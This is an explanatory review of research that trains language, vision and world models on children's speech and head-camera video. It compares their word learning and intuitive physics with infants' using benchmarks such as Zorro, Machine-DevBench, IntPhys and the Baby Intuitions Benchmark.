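The competition's corpora combine text from many sources, so training on them can't show what a model would learn from one household's speech. Feng and colleagues used transcripts from 20 English-speaking families whose children, aged 6 to 36 months, wore head-mounted cameras. Using only the text, they trained GPT-2 and GPT-BERT, each in two sizes, on each family's transcripts separately and on all the families' transcripts combined.

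They used four tests. Zorro is a grammar test like BLiMP with a small vocabulary. The second test compares the model's similarity scores for word meanings with people's ratings. COMPS tells a model that an unfamiliar thing belongs to a familiar category, such as birds, and tests whether the model applies that category's properties to it. EWoK tests whether a model can distinguish plausible from implausible everyday situations. The researchers dropped any question containing a word missing from the families' transcripts. The table gives results for the larger version of GPT-2.

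| Training text | Tokens | Grammar (guessing: 50%) | Word similarity (no relation: 0; perfect: 1) | Properties of categories (guessing: 50%) | Everyday knowledge (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average of 20) | 142,000 | 55.2% | 0.05 | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| The family with the most text | 726,000 | 58.1% | 0.04 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 0.15 | 50.5% | 50.1% |

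With more text, the models clearly improve at grammar and improve a little at word meaning, but their everyday knowledge stays at chance. This makes sense for a learner that has only words. Transcripts contain many examples of when a verb should be singular or plural, but parents rarely tell a toddler that a cup falls when you let go of it, because the toddler can see that.

But 2.8 million tokens is only about 2 million words, which a child at the middle rate in the first table hears in a little over three months. The models might have learned more about meaning from several years of speech. To test larger amounts, Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of conversations between children and adults written by GPT-4, and those models' scores for meaning and everyday knowledge rose faster. However, GPT-4 had learned from far more language than any child hears, and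 its conversations may include much of what real parents leave unsaid.

Some families' transcripts trained better models than others, and the amount of text did not explain all of the difference. Results also depended on features such as the variety of words and the way adults and children took turns, which are broadly the features psychologists associate with good input for children. Mixing text from more families while keeping the total the same had no consistent effect. The probability the models assigned to a word correlated with when children learn it, so some of what makes a word easy for a model also makes it easy for a child.

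### One model for each child

The First 1,000 Days project at Princeton comes closest to giving a machine one child's experience of language. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, recorded video and sound in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, starting in the first months of a child's life and continuing in most cases until the child was nearly three. They then trained a separate model for each of eight children. The transcripts of speech around these children contain 6 to 27 million words each. A preprint appeared in March 2026, and in November Кузнецова–Фантони (2026), in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, reported that *Science* had published the study.

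The models in the competition receive written words already separated by spaces, whereas Raviv and colleagues' models receive sound and have to learn that it contains words. Each model has an encoder, which cuts the sound into 20-millisecond slices and learns to sort them into 512 types, and a decoder, which learns to predict which type comes next. When the decoder can reliably predict a whole stretch of sound, the model adds that stretch to a dictionary.

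The researchers trained each model on speech from its child's days in order, starting with two hours a day and reaching eight by 14 months. At the end of each day, they also trained it on a sample of earlier speech, mostly recent, which they compare to how the brain is thought to rehearse memories during sleep. Training one model on 30 months of speech took 42 hours on a single graphics processor.

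The model for a child the researchers call Coral learned to distinguish 38 of the 39 speech sounds of English by about 15 months. Each month, Coral's parents marked the words she understood on a checklist of 649 common words. By 24 months the model had learned nearly all 649 words, at about the pace the researchers estimated for Coral. Across the eight children, each model reached each stage of vocabulary growth within 22 days of its child on average.

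That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had adjusted each model to its child. They used the age at which the child understood 50 words to set how often the model updated itself, and the age at which the child knew about half the list to set the point at which word learning speeds up. They also chose the amount of rehearsal that gave the best match. The models and children were therefore likely to reach the halfway point at similar ages. The models matched the steepness of each child's vocabulary growth less well, starting a little late and then learning too fast. They also learned nouns in an order that agreed well with the children's, which is better evidence because none of these adjustments fixed that order directly.

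"Learning a word" also meant different things for the child and the model. A child counted as knowing a word when a parent reported that the child understood it. The model counted as knowing a word once it had confidently predicted the word's sound at least 15 times. It did not learn what words referred to, so it could learn the sound of "ball" without being able to pick out a ball.

The audio was also easier to follow than what the children heard. Real homes have echoes, televisions and people talking over each other, so the researchers had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud in eight clear female voices, one resembling the mother's. They plan for later versions to separate speech from noise and to use what the child could see.

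When given only 30% of the daily speech, Coral's model learned 80 of the 649 words by 24 months. With 10%, or slightly less than an hour a day, it learned none. An hour of speech in these homes contains about 3,500 words, which is close to the lowest daily estimate for real children in the first table. Children who hear that little still learn to talk, so they must learn more from each hour of speech than the model does.

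The model also learned words poorly without enough rehearsal. It had to process each day's speech 25 to 30 times, and even five times was too few. Coral's home supplied about 10 million words a year, so her model processed at least 250 million. Raviv and colleagues cite evidence that sleep helps infants retain and generalise the meanings of new words. This makes some rehearsal plausible, but falls far short of showing that infants go over each day's speech 25 times.

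### What the models say about innate grammar

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children could not learn grammar from what they hear unless they were born with some knowledge of what grammars are like. The speech around them fits endless possible grammars, yet they reliably arrive at the same complicated rules. Questions are the usual example. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, a child moves "is" to the front. Moving the first "is" in the sentence would work here, and so would moving the "is" that belongs to the main clause. The two rules give different results for a longer sentence such as "The dog that is barking is hungry":

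- First "is": Is the dog that barking is hungry?
- Main-clause "is": Is the dog that is barking hungry?

Chomsky's followers think that children hear too few questions of the second kind to learn the right rule from examples alone. Researchers can test this with language models, since nobody builds grammar into them. If a model learned the right rule from as many words as a child hears, children wouldn't need innate grammar to learn it, although they might still have some. In one of the nine studies that Bazin and colleagues compared, Yedetore and colleagues (2023) ran this test on networks trained on 9.6 million words from conversations with children.

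This argument works only if the model has no advantages that children lack, and most models so far have had several. The BabyLM winners were trained on encyclopedia articles that no toddler hears, went through all their training text several times, and never had to pick out words from a stream of sound. The First 1,000 Days models don't have the first or last of these advantages, but they have been compared with children only on sounds and words, while Chomsky's argument is about sentences.

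Failures are also hard to interpret, because the models lack information that children have. A child who hears "Is the dog hungry?" can usually see the dog and the empty bowl, and can guess what the speaker wants to know. A model trained on transcripts has only the words, so when it gets a rule wrong, the cause might be the lack of innate grammar or the lack of this context. The design of these networks also gives them inductive biases, which nobody chose to resemble a child's.

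The evidence weighs against the strongest version of the nativist claim, that little grammar can be learned from exposure alone. A network with no built-in grammar improves from 50% to 67% on simple grammar tests after training on about 2 million words. This is weaker evidence about the full set of rules that a five-year-old uses, on which models trained on this much language still generally fall short of people.

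Doing well on these tests is also only a small part of knowing a language. BLiMP doesn't test conversation, so a model could get every pair right without being able to ask for a drink or hold the short conversations a three-year-old can.

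## Models trained on what a child sees

Word counts may understate how much a child takes in. Yann LeCun argues that if we count what arrives through the eyes, a four-year-old has received at least as much data as the largest language models. Researchers can now partly test how much can be learned from that visual experience by training models on video from cameras that babies wore on their heads.

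### Counting the bytes

Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out an early version of LeCun's calculation. It assumes that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours (about 11 hours a day) and that each eye's optic nerve has a million fibres:

- Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1,150 trillion bytes
- Language model: 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes ≈ 20 trillion bytes

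The child's total is about 58 times as large, which LeCun gives as 50.

Most of this advantage comes from assuming that each fibre carries 10 bytes per second. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a later estimate by LeCun that puts both the child's visual input and all the text on the internet at roughly 100 trillion bytes. The formula gives that total for the child if each fibre carries one byte per second. Other estimates put the flow to the brain at 1 to 10 megabits (million bits) per second. The table compares these rates with Llama 3's training text, which comes to about 30 trillion bytes at two bytes per token.

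| Assumed flow from both eyes | Child's total by age four | Compared with Llama 3's training text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes per second per fibre | 1,150 trillion bytes | 38 times as large |
| 1 byte per second per fibre | 115 trillion bytes | 3.8 times as large |
| 10 megabits per second | 72 trillion bytes | 2.4 times as large |
| 1 megabit per second | 7.2 trillion bytes | A quarter as large |

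Depending on the rate, the child has received far more data than the model or somewhat less. Either way, the gap is much smaller than the factor of 290,000 we get by counting words for a five-year-old.

But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. At LeCun's original rate, a toddler who stares at a wall for a minute receives 1.2 billion bytes, nearly all of which repeat what came a moment before. LeCun answers that this redundancy is useful. In self-supervised learning, a model learns by predicting one part of its data from another, which would be impossible if the parts had nothing in common. This is a good reason to think machines can learn from video, but it doesn't show that a byte of video contains as much information as a byte of text. Video usually compresses much further than text.

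Children born blind are a harder problem for the argument. They receive none of these bytes but still learn to talk and to reason about objects and people, though some of these abilities often come later. A defender of LeCun could reply that touch and hearing also supply a lot of data. If so, the trillions of bytes from the eyes aren't necessary for most of what a five-year-old can do.

### Learning words from one child's camera

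*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first model trained to link words with things using one child's recordings. The child, Sam, occasionally wore a head-mounted camera between the ages of 6 and 25 months. His recordings are part of SAYCam, a collection of about 400 hours of video from three children. The researchers used 61 hours of Sam's video, about 1% of his waking hours in that period, and paired 600,000 still frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances.

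One network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each utterance. Training makes the two lists more similar when the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less similar when they didn't. This is contrastive learning. In its usual form, the model scores a frame against every utterance in a small batch, and training lowers this penalty:

penalty = −log [ exp(*s*ₘ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ) ]

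Here *s*ⱼ is the scaled similarity between the frame and utterance *j*, and *s*ₘ is the score for the utterance that went with the frame. Suppose a frame shows a ball, and the scores are 2 for "Throw the ball", 1 for "Want some more?" and 0 for "Time for bed". The correct utterance, "Throw the ball", gets a share of 0.67, and the penalty is 0.41. If training raises its score to 4, the share becomes 0.94 and the penalty falls to 0.07.

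No single frame shows which object "ball" refers to, since the room also contains a rug and a chair. But the rug also appears during many other utterances, and over enough examples the ball appears most consistently with the word. The researchers estimate that the model can learn many early words from ten to a hundred such examples.

In the test, the model had to match a word to one of four pictures. Vong and colleagues also tested versions of the model that lacked part of the training, as well as CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pictures paired with text from the web.

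| Model | Frames from Sam's recordings (22 words) | Unfamiliar pictures on a white background (64 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Sam's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with frames and utterances paired at random | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with an untrained vision network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

Randomly pairing what Sam saw with what he heard removes nearly all of the learning, so the model must be using the connection between them. It is almost as good as CLIP on frames from Sam's recordings, but only modestly better than guessing on unfamiliar pictures, where it scored above 50% on just 16 of the 64 words. Much of what it learned about "ball" seems to be specific to the balls in Sam's house.

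Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, objected that the study's bearing on how children actually learn words "is less clear" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*). The model learns only by association, so its success shows that association can be enough to start learning some nouns, but Sam may have learned the same nouns by working out what his parents meant. The model's mistakes suggest that it learns somewhat differently from children. According to Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, it did well on "sand" and "car" but no better than guessing on "hand" and "room", and Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, said this doesn't match the words children learn fastest. The tests covered only nouns for things a camera can see.

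Even so, the result changed the mind of Jessica Sullivan, a psychologist who helped collect the recordings. She told the magazine that she used to think nobody could learn a word's meaning without specific built-in machinery.

### Larger recordings and a harder test

A model can learn some nouns from 61 hours of video, and more video might teach it a lot more. *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger collection of high-resolution head-camera video to help researchers study the data gap. The 2025 release has more than 860 hours, or about three months of waking time for one child. The video comes from over 30 children, most of it from the first three years of life.

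*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) used this video to test whether vision-language models (VLMs) can learn as children do. The researchers, from Meta, Stanford, the École Normale Supérieure and the University of Tokyo, suspected that VLMs depend on captions that describe the picture. Parents rarely describe what is in front of their child, and instead say things like "Where did it go?" or talk about lunch.

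To measure this, Lin and colleagues used an existing model to score how well each utterance fits its picture. They also scored random pairs of utterances and pictures. Their alignment score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of scores. It is 0 if the real pairs fit no better than random ones and 1 if the two sets don't overlap. They compared BabyView with Ego4D (video from cameras worn by adults), HowTo (instructional videos) and COCO-MC (photographs with captions).

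They trained two kinds of VLM on each set. One is contrastive, like the model trained on Sam's recordings, and the other learns to write captions. They trained every model from scratch on similar amounts of data: about 4 million images, 1.1 million words, and between 400,000 and 500,000 image-text pairs.

### Machine-DevBench

An earlier test, DevBench, took its tasks from experiments with children, but it was poorly suited to these models. One of its word tests has only 75 questions about 28 words. In another, 21% of the words never occur in the BabyView transcripts, so a model could fail because the word was not in its training data.

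Lin and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates a new test, Machine-DevBench, from the training vocabulary. They used only words that occur in all four training sets, including words that appear just once in a model's training data and words that appear more than 512 times. The test can thus separate a failure to learn a word from a lack of opportunity to learn it, and show how much repetition helps.

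The test has about 3,700 questions, each with two pictures, and guessing scores 50%. A noun question might require the model to pick out a dog rather than a cat, and an adjective question a red mug rather than a blue one. In the eight grammar tasks, the model has to match pictures with sentences such as "The dog is chasing the cat" and "The cat is chasing the dog".

| Training set | Alignment score | Contrastive model | Caption-writing model |
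|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Ego4D | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| HowTo | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| COCO-MC | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The models trained on children's video learned almost nothing that this test can detect. On nouns alone, the contrastive model scored 52.0% after training on BabyView and 77.5% after training on captioned photographs.

The low-scoring models are small ones that Lin and colleagues trained from scratch, although some press accounts reported that cutting-edge models had failed the test. Four existing VLMs, trained on huge amounts of web data, scored between 78.8% and 93.4%. Meta's *Leaderboard* lists such models for reference only, because the associated competition allows only BabyView as training data. Some of the four VLMs' scores may be inflated, because AI models made the pictures, and questions that other AI models judged unclear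 were discarded. One of the four belongs to the same family as the model that filtered the word questions.

The researchers conclude that alignment causes the difference. As evidence, they gave some of the captioned photographs the wrong captions. The contrastive model's score fell from 66.5% to 65.9% with a quarter of the captions wrong, 64.6% with half wrong, 61.2% with three-quarters wrong, and 48.8% with all of them wrong. This shows that the models need matching captions, but not many, since the model with three-quarters of its captions wrong still did much better than the one trained on BabyView. So either fewer than a quarter of the remarks in BabyView match the picture, or something else about the video also makes it hard to learn from, such as blur or the small number of homes.

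The models also had too few words to learn from. At the middle rate in the previous section, a child hears 1.1 million words in less than two months, and a two-month-old wouldn't pass this test either. The shortage of words can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained on captioned photographs had no more of them. Each model was also limited by learning from still frames paired with whatever someone was saying at the time. If a parent says "ball" two seconds after the ball rolls out of view, that method treats the remark as a mismatch, while a child might remember the ball.

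Adding pictures didn't help with language either. The text network trained on BabyView's transcripts scored 76% on the Zorro grammar test before it saw any pictures. Lin and colleagues also tested it on everyday knowledge that transcripts leave out and pictures might supply. They checked whether it preferred true sentences about how things look, such as "The banana is yellow", to false ones. It scored 64.5% before training with pictures and 64.1% afterwards.

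Machine-DevBench has no scores for children, so it can't show how far these models are from a toddler. Its link with children is indirect, since models that do well on it also tend to do well on DevBench, which includes comparisons with human responses. On DevBench's two word tests, the model trained on Sam's recordings scored 59.2% with two pictures to choose from and 27.7% with four, both close to guessing. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) draws more directly on tests for young children, adapting the vision-related parts of the NIH Baby Toolbox into ten tests of abilities such as memory and spatial reasoning.

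### Learning about objects without words

Models can learn much more from the same video if they don't have to connect it with speech. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on 868 hours of BabyView video. "Zero-shot" means the model can do a task without training on examples of it.

During training, the network receives one video frame and 10% of a second frame from 0.15 to 0.45 seconds later, shown as small squares scattered at random. It has to predict the rest of the second frame, and training reduces the average squared error in the pixels. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the squares mainly help the network work out how things have moved. To fill in the gaps, it has to learn which parts of a scene move together.

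Researchers can then get answers out of the network by changing its input slightly and comparing the predictions. To find the outline of a cup, they shift one small square of the cup and see which other pixels the network predicts will move with it. If the handle moves and the table stays still, the outline includes the handle but not the table. To judge distance, they give the network views from two positions, like those of a person's two eyes, and measure how far each point shifts between them, since nearer points shift more.

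The model could tell which of two points was farther away more than 90% of the time. It outlined objects about as well as some systems trained on human-labelled pictures, though not as well as the best one. It also scored close to 100% in most categories of a test about hands and objects, which includes what happens when a hand pushes one object into another or removes an object's support.

A version trained on only 132 hours of video from a single child, aged 9 to 30 months, did about as well as the full version on most tasks, even when it saw the video only once, in order of the child's age. Those 132 hours are less than 1% of the 16,000 waking hours in LeCun's calculation. A child may need only a small part of their visual input to learn to see objects and depth, in which case the total number of bytes is a poor measure of how hard the learning is.

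The physics test is easier than it sounds, though. The model was shown where the hand would end up, and its prediction only had to be closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was. The test also didn't check whether the model predicts that a hidden object still exists, which is the best-known question about infants' knowledge of objects. The model only compares two frames less than half a second apart, so it can't keep track of a ball that has been behind a box for several seconds.

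The pixel predictor did better on the physics test than V-JEPA 2 when both had trained on the children's video, even though V-JEPA 2 is based on the approach of LeCun, who thinks predicting pixels is wasteful. However, V-JEPA 2 also came close to 100% with its usual training data. And the small squares make pixel prediction much easier, since showing 10% of the second frame removes about 90% of the error. When the future is truly uncertain, the pixel predictor's predictions blur, as LeCun would expect.

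The other dispute is about core knowledge. Aw and colleagues argue that their results challenge the view that infants need extensive innate knowledge of objects, since the network started with none. But the researchers supplied the rule that things that move together belong to the same object, which is close to one of the principles infants are supposed to start with. Aw and colleagues accept that something has to be built in, and suggest that evolution could have provided simple procedures for using what the brain learns, which would be much less than a full set of beliefs about objects.

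### What a head camera leaves out

Recordings don't capture touch. Aw and colleagues' physics test couldn't show whether the model distinguishes heavy objects from light ones, because a hand in a video pushes both in the same way. A child who picks up a full bucket and then an empty one feels the difference immediately.

A model trained on a recording also can't choose what happens next. The video reflects some of the child's choices, since the camera turns when the child looks at something interesting. But a baby who drops a spoon can drop it again or try a cup instead, while the model gets only the drops the baby chose to make. Gopnik thinks machines lack this kind of learning by experiment.

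The most important thing these models lack for learning words may be an adult who responds to them. When a child points at a dog, a parent will often say "dog" at that moment, which solves much of the matching problem that the models in EgoBabyVLM failed to solve. Lin and colleagues list gaze, pointing and shared attention among the cues that future models should use. They also removed the child's speech from the transcripts to avoid training on babble, so their models received the parents' replies without the sounds that had prompted them.

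Blind children are nearly the reverse case, since they learn to talk without seeing but have touch, action and adults who respond to them. This suggests that these other experiences matter more for language than the amount of visual data. But a blind child also has a human brain, so the comparison can't show how much a machine would gain from such experiences.

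## Infant experiments repeated on machines

Aw and colleagues didn't test whether the model they trained on babies' video predicts that a hidden object still exists. Psychologists can test this in infants who don't yet talk, and AI researchers have adapted their method for models.

### How the test works on infants

In a violation-of-expectation test, infants watch two closely matched events, one possible and one impossible. If they look longer at the impossible event, researchers conclude that the infants expected something else.

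In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung up and over like a drawbridge. Once the infants were bored with it, the experimenters put a box in the screen's path. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, it swung all the way over, as if the box had gone. The infants looked longer at the full swing, although they had already seen that movement many times. This suggests that they remembered the hidden box and expected it to block the screen.

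Critics have a simpler explanation, which is that infants sometimes prefer to keep looking at something they haven't quite tired of, and the full swing was the movement they already knew.

### How it works on a model

A model has no gaze to measure, so researchers measure its prediction errors instead. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, the Meta video model that follows LeCun's architecture, in these steps:

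1. The model receives the first few frames of a film.
2. It predicts what comes next. V-JEPA predicts an abstract description of the coming frames, while some other models predict the pixels.
3. The researchers compare the prediction with what the film actually shows. The size of the error counts as the model's surprise.
4. They repeat this along the film and average the errors.
5. They do the same for the matching film. The model scores a point if its error is larger for the impossible film.

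Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, and then the screen drops. The table gives invented errors for a model that watches both versions.

| Part of the film | Possible: the ball is there | Impossible: the floor is bare |
|---|---|---|
| The ball rolls towards the screen | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The screen hides the ball | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The screen drops | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The average is 0.08 higher for the impossible film, so the model scores a point. It would also score a point if the difference were 0.001. Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right.

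A model with no memory could produce the same numbers if it predicted bare floors badly. IntPhys, a widely used collection of test films, guards against this by adding a second pair of films in which nothing rolls behind the screen. In that pair, the bare floor is the possible outcome and a ball is the impossible one. The model with no memory would again have the larger error for the bare floor, so it would get this pair wrong and score 50% over the four films.

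VLMs answer in words, so researchers usually ask them whether a film is plausible, but a model that always answers yes is right half the time. *PhysMRV* (2026) reports that on one set of films, the VLM Qwen3-VL judged 94.5% of the possible films correctly but only 2.2% of the impossible ones. The paper's proposed method raised accuracy on the impossible films to 49.6% but lowered it on the possible ones to 66.4%.

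### PLATO

DeepMind's PLATO was an early success with this method. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) tested it on five expectations about objects: that they continue to exist, move along unbroken paths, keep their shape and color, don't pass through each other, and don't swerve for no reason. The test films came in sets of four, two showing possible events and two showing impossible ones, and each film was only 15 frames long.

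Unlike most video models, PLATO received information from the researchers about which pixels belonged to which object, and it kept a separate description of each object. After training on films of ordinary events, its prediction errors were larger for impossible films than for possible ones on all five expectations. Similar models that learned from the same films without this division into objects did much worse. Susan Hespos, a psychologist who wrote an editorial about the study, told Scientific American that learning from experience can achieve a lot but has limits.

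So dividing a scene into objects makes physics easier to learn. PLATO can't show whether infants are born able to do this, because its designers divided the scenes for it.

### V-JEPA and the harder films of IntPhys 2

V-JEPA receives only video, with no information about objects. In February 2025, Garrido and colleagues reported that it picked out the impossible film in 98% of IntPhys pairs. It scored 66% on GRASP, another set of computer-generated films, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, a set of real films. Two vision-language models and a model that predicts pixels did only slightly better than untrained networks.

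V-JEPA did better on some principles than others. On GRASP, a smaller version scored 98.1% on whether objects need support and 70.7% on whether they persist when hidden. It was not reliably better than an untrained network on solidity or collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA's training data contains too few collisions, or that learning about them requires acting on objects. The scores are best cases because the researchers chose how many frames each model received before predicting, separately for each principle, to get the highest score.

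They conclude that a machine doesn't need built-in core knowledge to learn intuitive physics. Their most striking evidence is that a version trained on only 128 hours of unique video, about as long as an infant is awake in two weeks, still scored above 70% on every principle in IntPhys. But the model processed those 128 hours about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of viewing. The result is good evidence that general-purpose learning can produce the expectations, but weak evidence that it can do so from an infant's experience.

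Some of the same researchers then made a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). They used a video game engine to produce 1,416 realistic films with shadows, cluttered backgrounds and, in many cases, a moving camera. Every film hides something from view, often for longer than in earlier tests. The table compares pairs of scores from June 2025.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
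| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B (Nvidia) | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (a VLM) | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| Adults | Not tested in this study | 96.4% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run, so these low scores may overstate the models' ability. They think memory is one likely cause of the drop, since V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. Realistic scenery seems to matter less for V-JEPA 2, which scored 54.0% on the simplest scenes and 59.4% on the most realistic. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, fell from 64.4% to 54.5%. No infant has taken this test, so the comparison is with adults, who may find it easier than an infant would.

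Results from 2026 are only a little higher. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports on small classifiers trained to spot impossible films from the internal activity of several video models, including video generators. They scored roughly 55% to 68% on IntPhys 2. The video generators did about as well as the models that predict abstract descriptions, which is some evidence against LeCun's view that generating pixels is the wrong way to learn physics.

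### Where in the film the error occurs

An average over a whole film can hide what produced the point. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the part of each picture where the impossible thing becomes visible, and measured the error only there and only from that moment on. They trained a V-JEPA model on the BabyView head-camera recordings and tested an early version of it on 150 pairs of PLATO's films:

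| | Larger error at the violation | No larger error at the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger error over the whole film | 47 pairs | 19 pairs |
| No larger error over the whole film | 24 pairs | 60 pairs |

The usual method would give this model 66 points out of 150, or 44%. But 19 of those points came from something elsewhere in the picture. The model also missed 24 points even though its error was larger in the right place, because the error in the rest of the picture outweighed it.

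How well a model appears to do can depend on the measure. A V-JEPA trained on the SAYCam recordings scored about 80% on whether objects move along unbroken paths, but only 54% when Xu and Cai considered the violation alone. With the same change, a much larger model trained on ordinary web video rose from about 68% to 73%. Infant research has a similar problem. In one study Xu and Cai cite, where infants looked revealed a reaction that their total looking time did not.

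After training, the BabyView model still scored near 50% on PLATO's films and in the mid-50s on IntPhys. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) drew on the SAYCam model to argue that watching may not be enough. But both models trained far less than Meta's V-JEPA, so it is too early to blame the results on video filmed from a baby's viewpoint. Counting repeats, the BabyView model processed about 1,500 hours of video and the SAYCam model about 260, compared with 30 years for the version of V-JEPA that had only 128 hours of unique video.

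A model can also beat chance without any expectations about objects. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, used four networks trained only on still images. They measured how smoothly each network's description of the picture changed from frame to frame, and picked the less smooth film as the impossible one. Each network alone scored between 58.8% and 61.7% on IntPhys 2, above V-JEPA 2's 57.5%. The researchers say they don't think these networks represent physics.

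The headline score of 93.3%, close to the adults', comes from combining the four networks by following whichever is most confident. I would wait for others to reproduce it, because a scoring error could produce almost the same figure from pure guessing. If four networks each guessed independently by coin toss, at least one would be right 93.75% of the time, and a scoring rule that accidentally gave credit whenever any network was right would count all of those cases as correct.

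### What V-JEPA 2 keeps of a hidden ball

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, looked for object permanence inside V-JEPA 2 instead of inferring it from a score. They hid a moving ball from the model and checked whether its prediction for the hidden part of the picture was closer to its own representation of a scene with the ball still there or of one with the ball gone.

For the version the researchers studied most, the prediction was closer to "still there" in 92% of scenes at the moment the ball disappeared, and in none about a quarter of a second later. For a stationary ball, the figure was 41% on average. When a box closed over the ball and opened half a second later, it was only 5%. The prediction stayed closer to "still there" for longer, about a second, when the researchers also hid most of the rest of the picture, as V-JEPA's training does.

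The model's encoder, which describes what is visible, still held some information about what was in the closed box, and a simple classifier could read it with at least 91% accuracy for three and a half seconds. But the predictor, which fills in what is hidden, barely used that information.

This same version scores 84.2% on IntPhys, which is supposed to test object permanence. Xie and Alanwar briefly trained it further on scenes with balls in boxes, after which it always predicted the ball in their test scenes, and its IntPhys score rose to 93.3%. But training without the boxes raised the score to 94.3%, and even training on scenes where objects jumped to a random position in every frame raised it to 88.7%. A higher IntPhys score therefore doesn't show that a model has learned that hidden objects persist. The experiment covers one family of models and mostly simple computer-generated scenes,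 but it shows that a little targeted training can add the ability.

Models detect a violation more easily when it happens in full view. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a small world model whose error reliably rises when an object jumps to another place. To detect the jump, the model has to predict the next moment but needs no memory of anything hidden.

### Predicting which way things will go

Tests that use impossible films show the model an outcome and measure its reaction. Producing the right outcome from the starting position alone is harder. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 video models on pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes, such as a box resting just inside the tipping point at a table's edge and the same box just past it. Each model generated a film of what happened next from each picture. A model scored only if it got both films right,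 so guessing would give 25%.

The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3% in November 2026. On computer-generated scenes, no model scored above 5.3%. A model can do worse than guessing here by producing the same outcome for both pictures, which always scores zero. Unclear films also counted as wrong.

The models' drawing ability is not the main obstacle. When Luo and colleagues stated the correct outcome in the instructions, the best model's score rose to 73.7%. A VLM that answered in words did better on the same pictures, so the pictures contained enough information. Gemini 3.6 Flash changed its answer for 61% of the small shifts that crossed the tipping point and 15% of shifts of the same size that didn't. The video models changed their answers about equally often in both cases.

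Two VLMs judged what happened in the generated films. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) warns that VLMs are unreliable judges of object permanence and solidity, but here they only had to report events, such as whether the box fell. That is much easier than judging whether the fall was physically possible.

Luo and colleagues did not include V-JEPA, so their study doesn't test LeCun's proposal. But it weakens the common assumption that models trained mainly on text must know less about the physical world than models trained on video. The video model was far ahead on the older IntPhys films, but the VLM was far ahead on the tipping-point pictures.

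### Agents and their goals

Infants have expectations about people as well as objects. In a 1998 study, the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants aged five and nine months a hand repeatedly reaching for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. She then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, even though reaching left was the more familiar movement. They seemed to expect the hand to reach for the same toy, not the same place.

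*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021), from Moira Dillon and Brenden Lake's groups at New York University, turns such studies into simple animations that infants and machines can both watch. Eight films show how an agent, drawn as a plain shape, behaves. A ninth shows it doing something that either fits or doesn't, and the machine scores if it finds the odd version less expected than its matching partner. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) lists five expectations that the benchmark covers:

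- An agent takes an efficient route to its goal, unless it has behaved inefficiently before.
- It prefers objects it has gone for in the past.
- Different agents can prefer different objects.
- An agent goes for a goal it can reach over one it can't.
- It takes intermediate steps when these help it reach a goal, such as removing a barrier.

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Gala Stojnić, Dillon, Lake and colleagues gave 11-month-olds and neural networks six tasks from the benchmark. The infants expected agents to pursue objects instead of places, and to move efficiently. The networks did not reproduce the infants' expectations. The networks had learned from animations of similar agents, so unfamiliar pictures probably don't fully explain the failure.

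The Bayesian program of 2022 did far better, scoring nearly perfectly on most of the tasks. Its designers had built in the idea that agents have goals and preferences, and the program inferred each agent's from the eight films. As with PLATO, the built-in structure helped a great deal, but it also made the problem easier because the program didn't have to learn that some shapes have goals.

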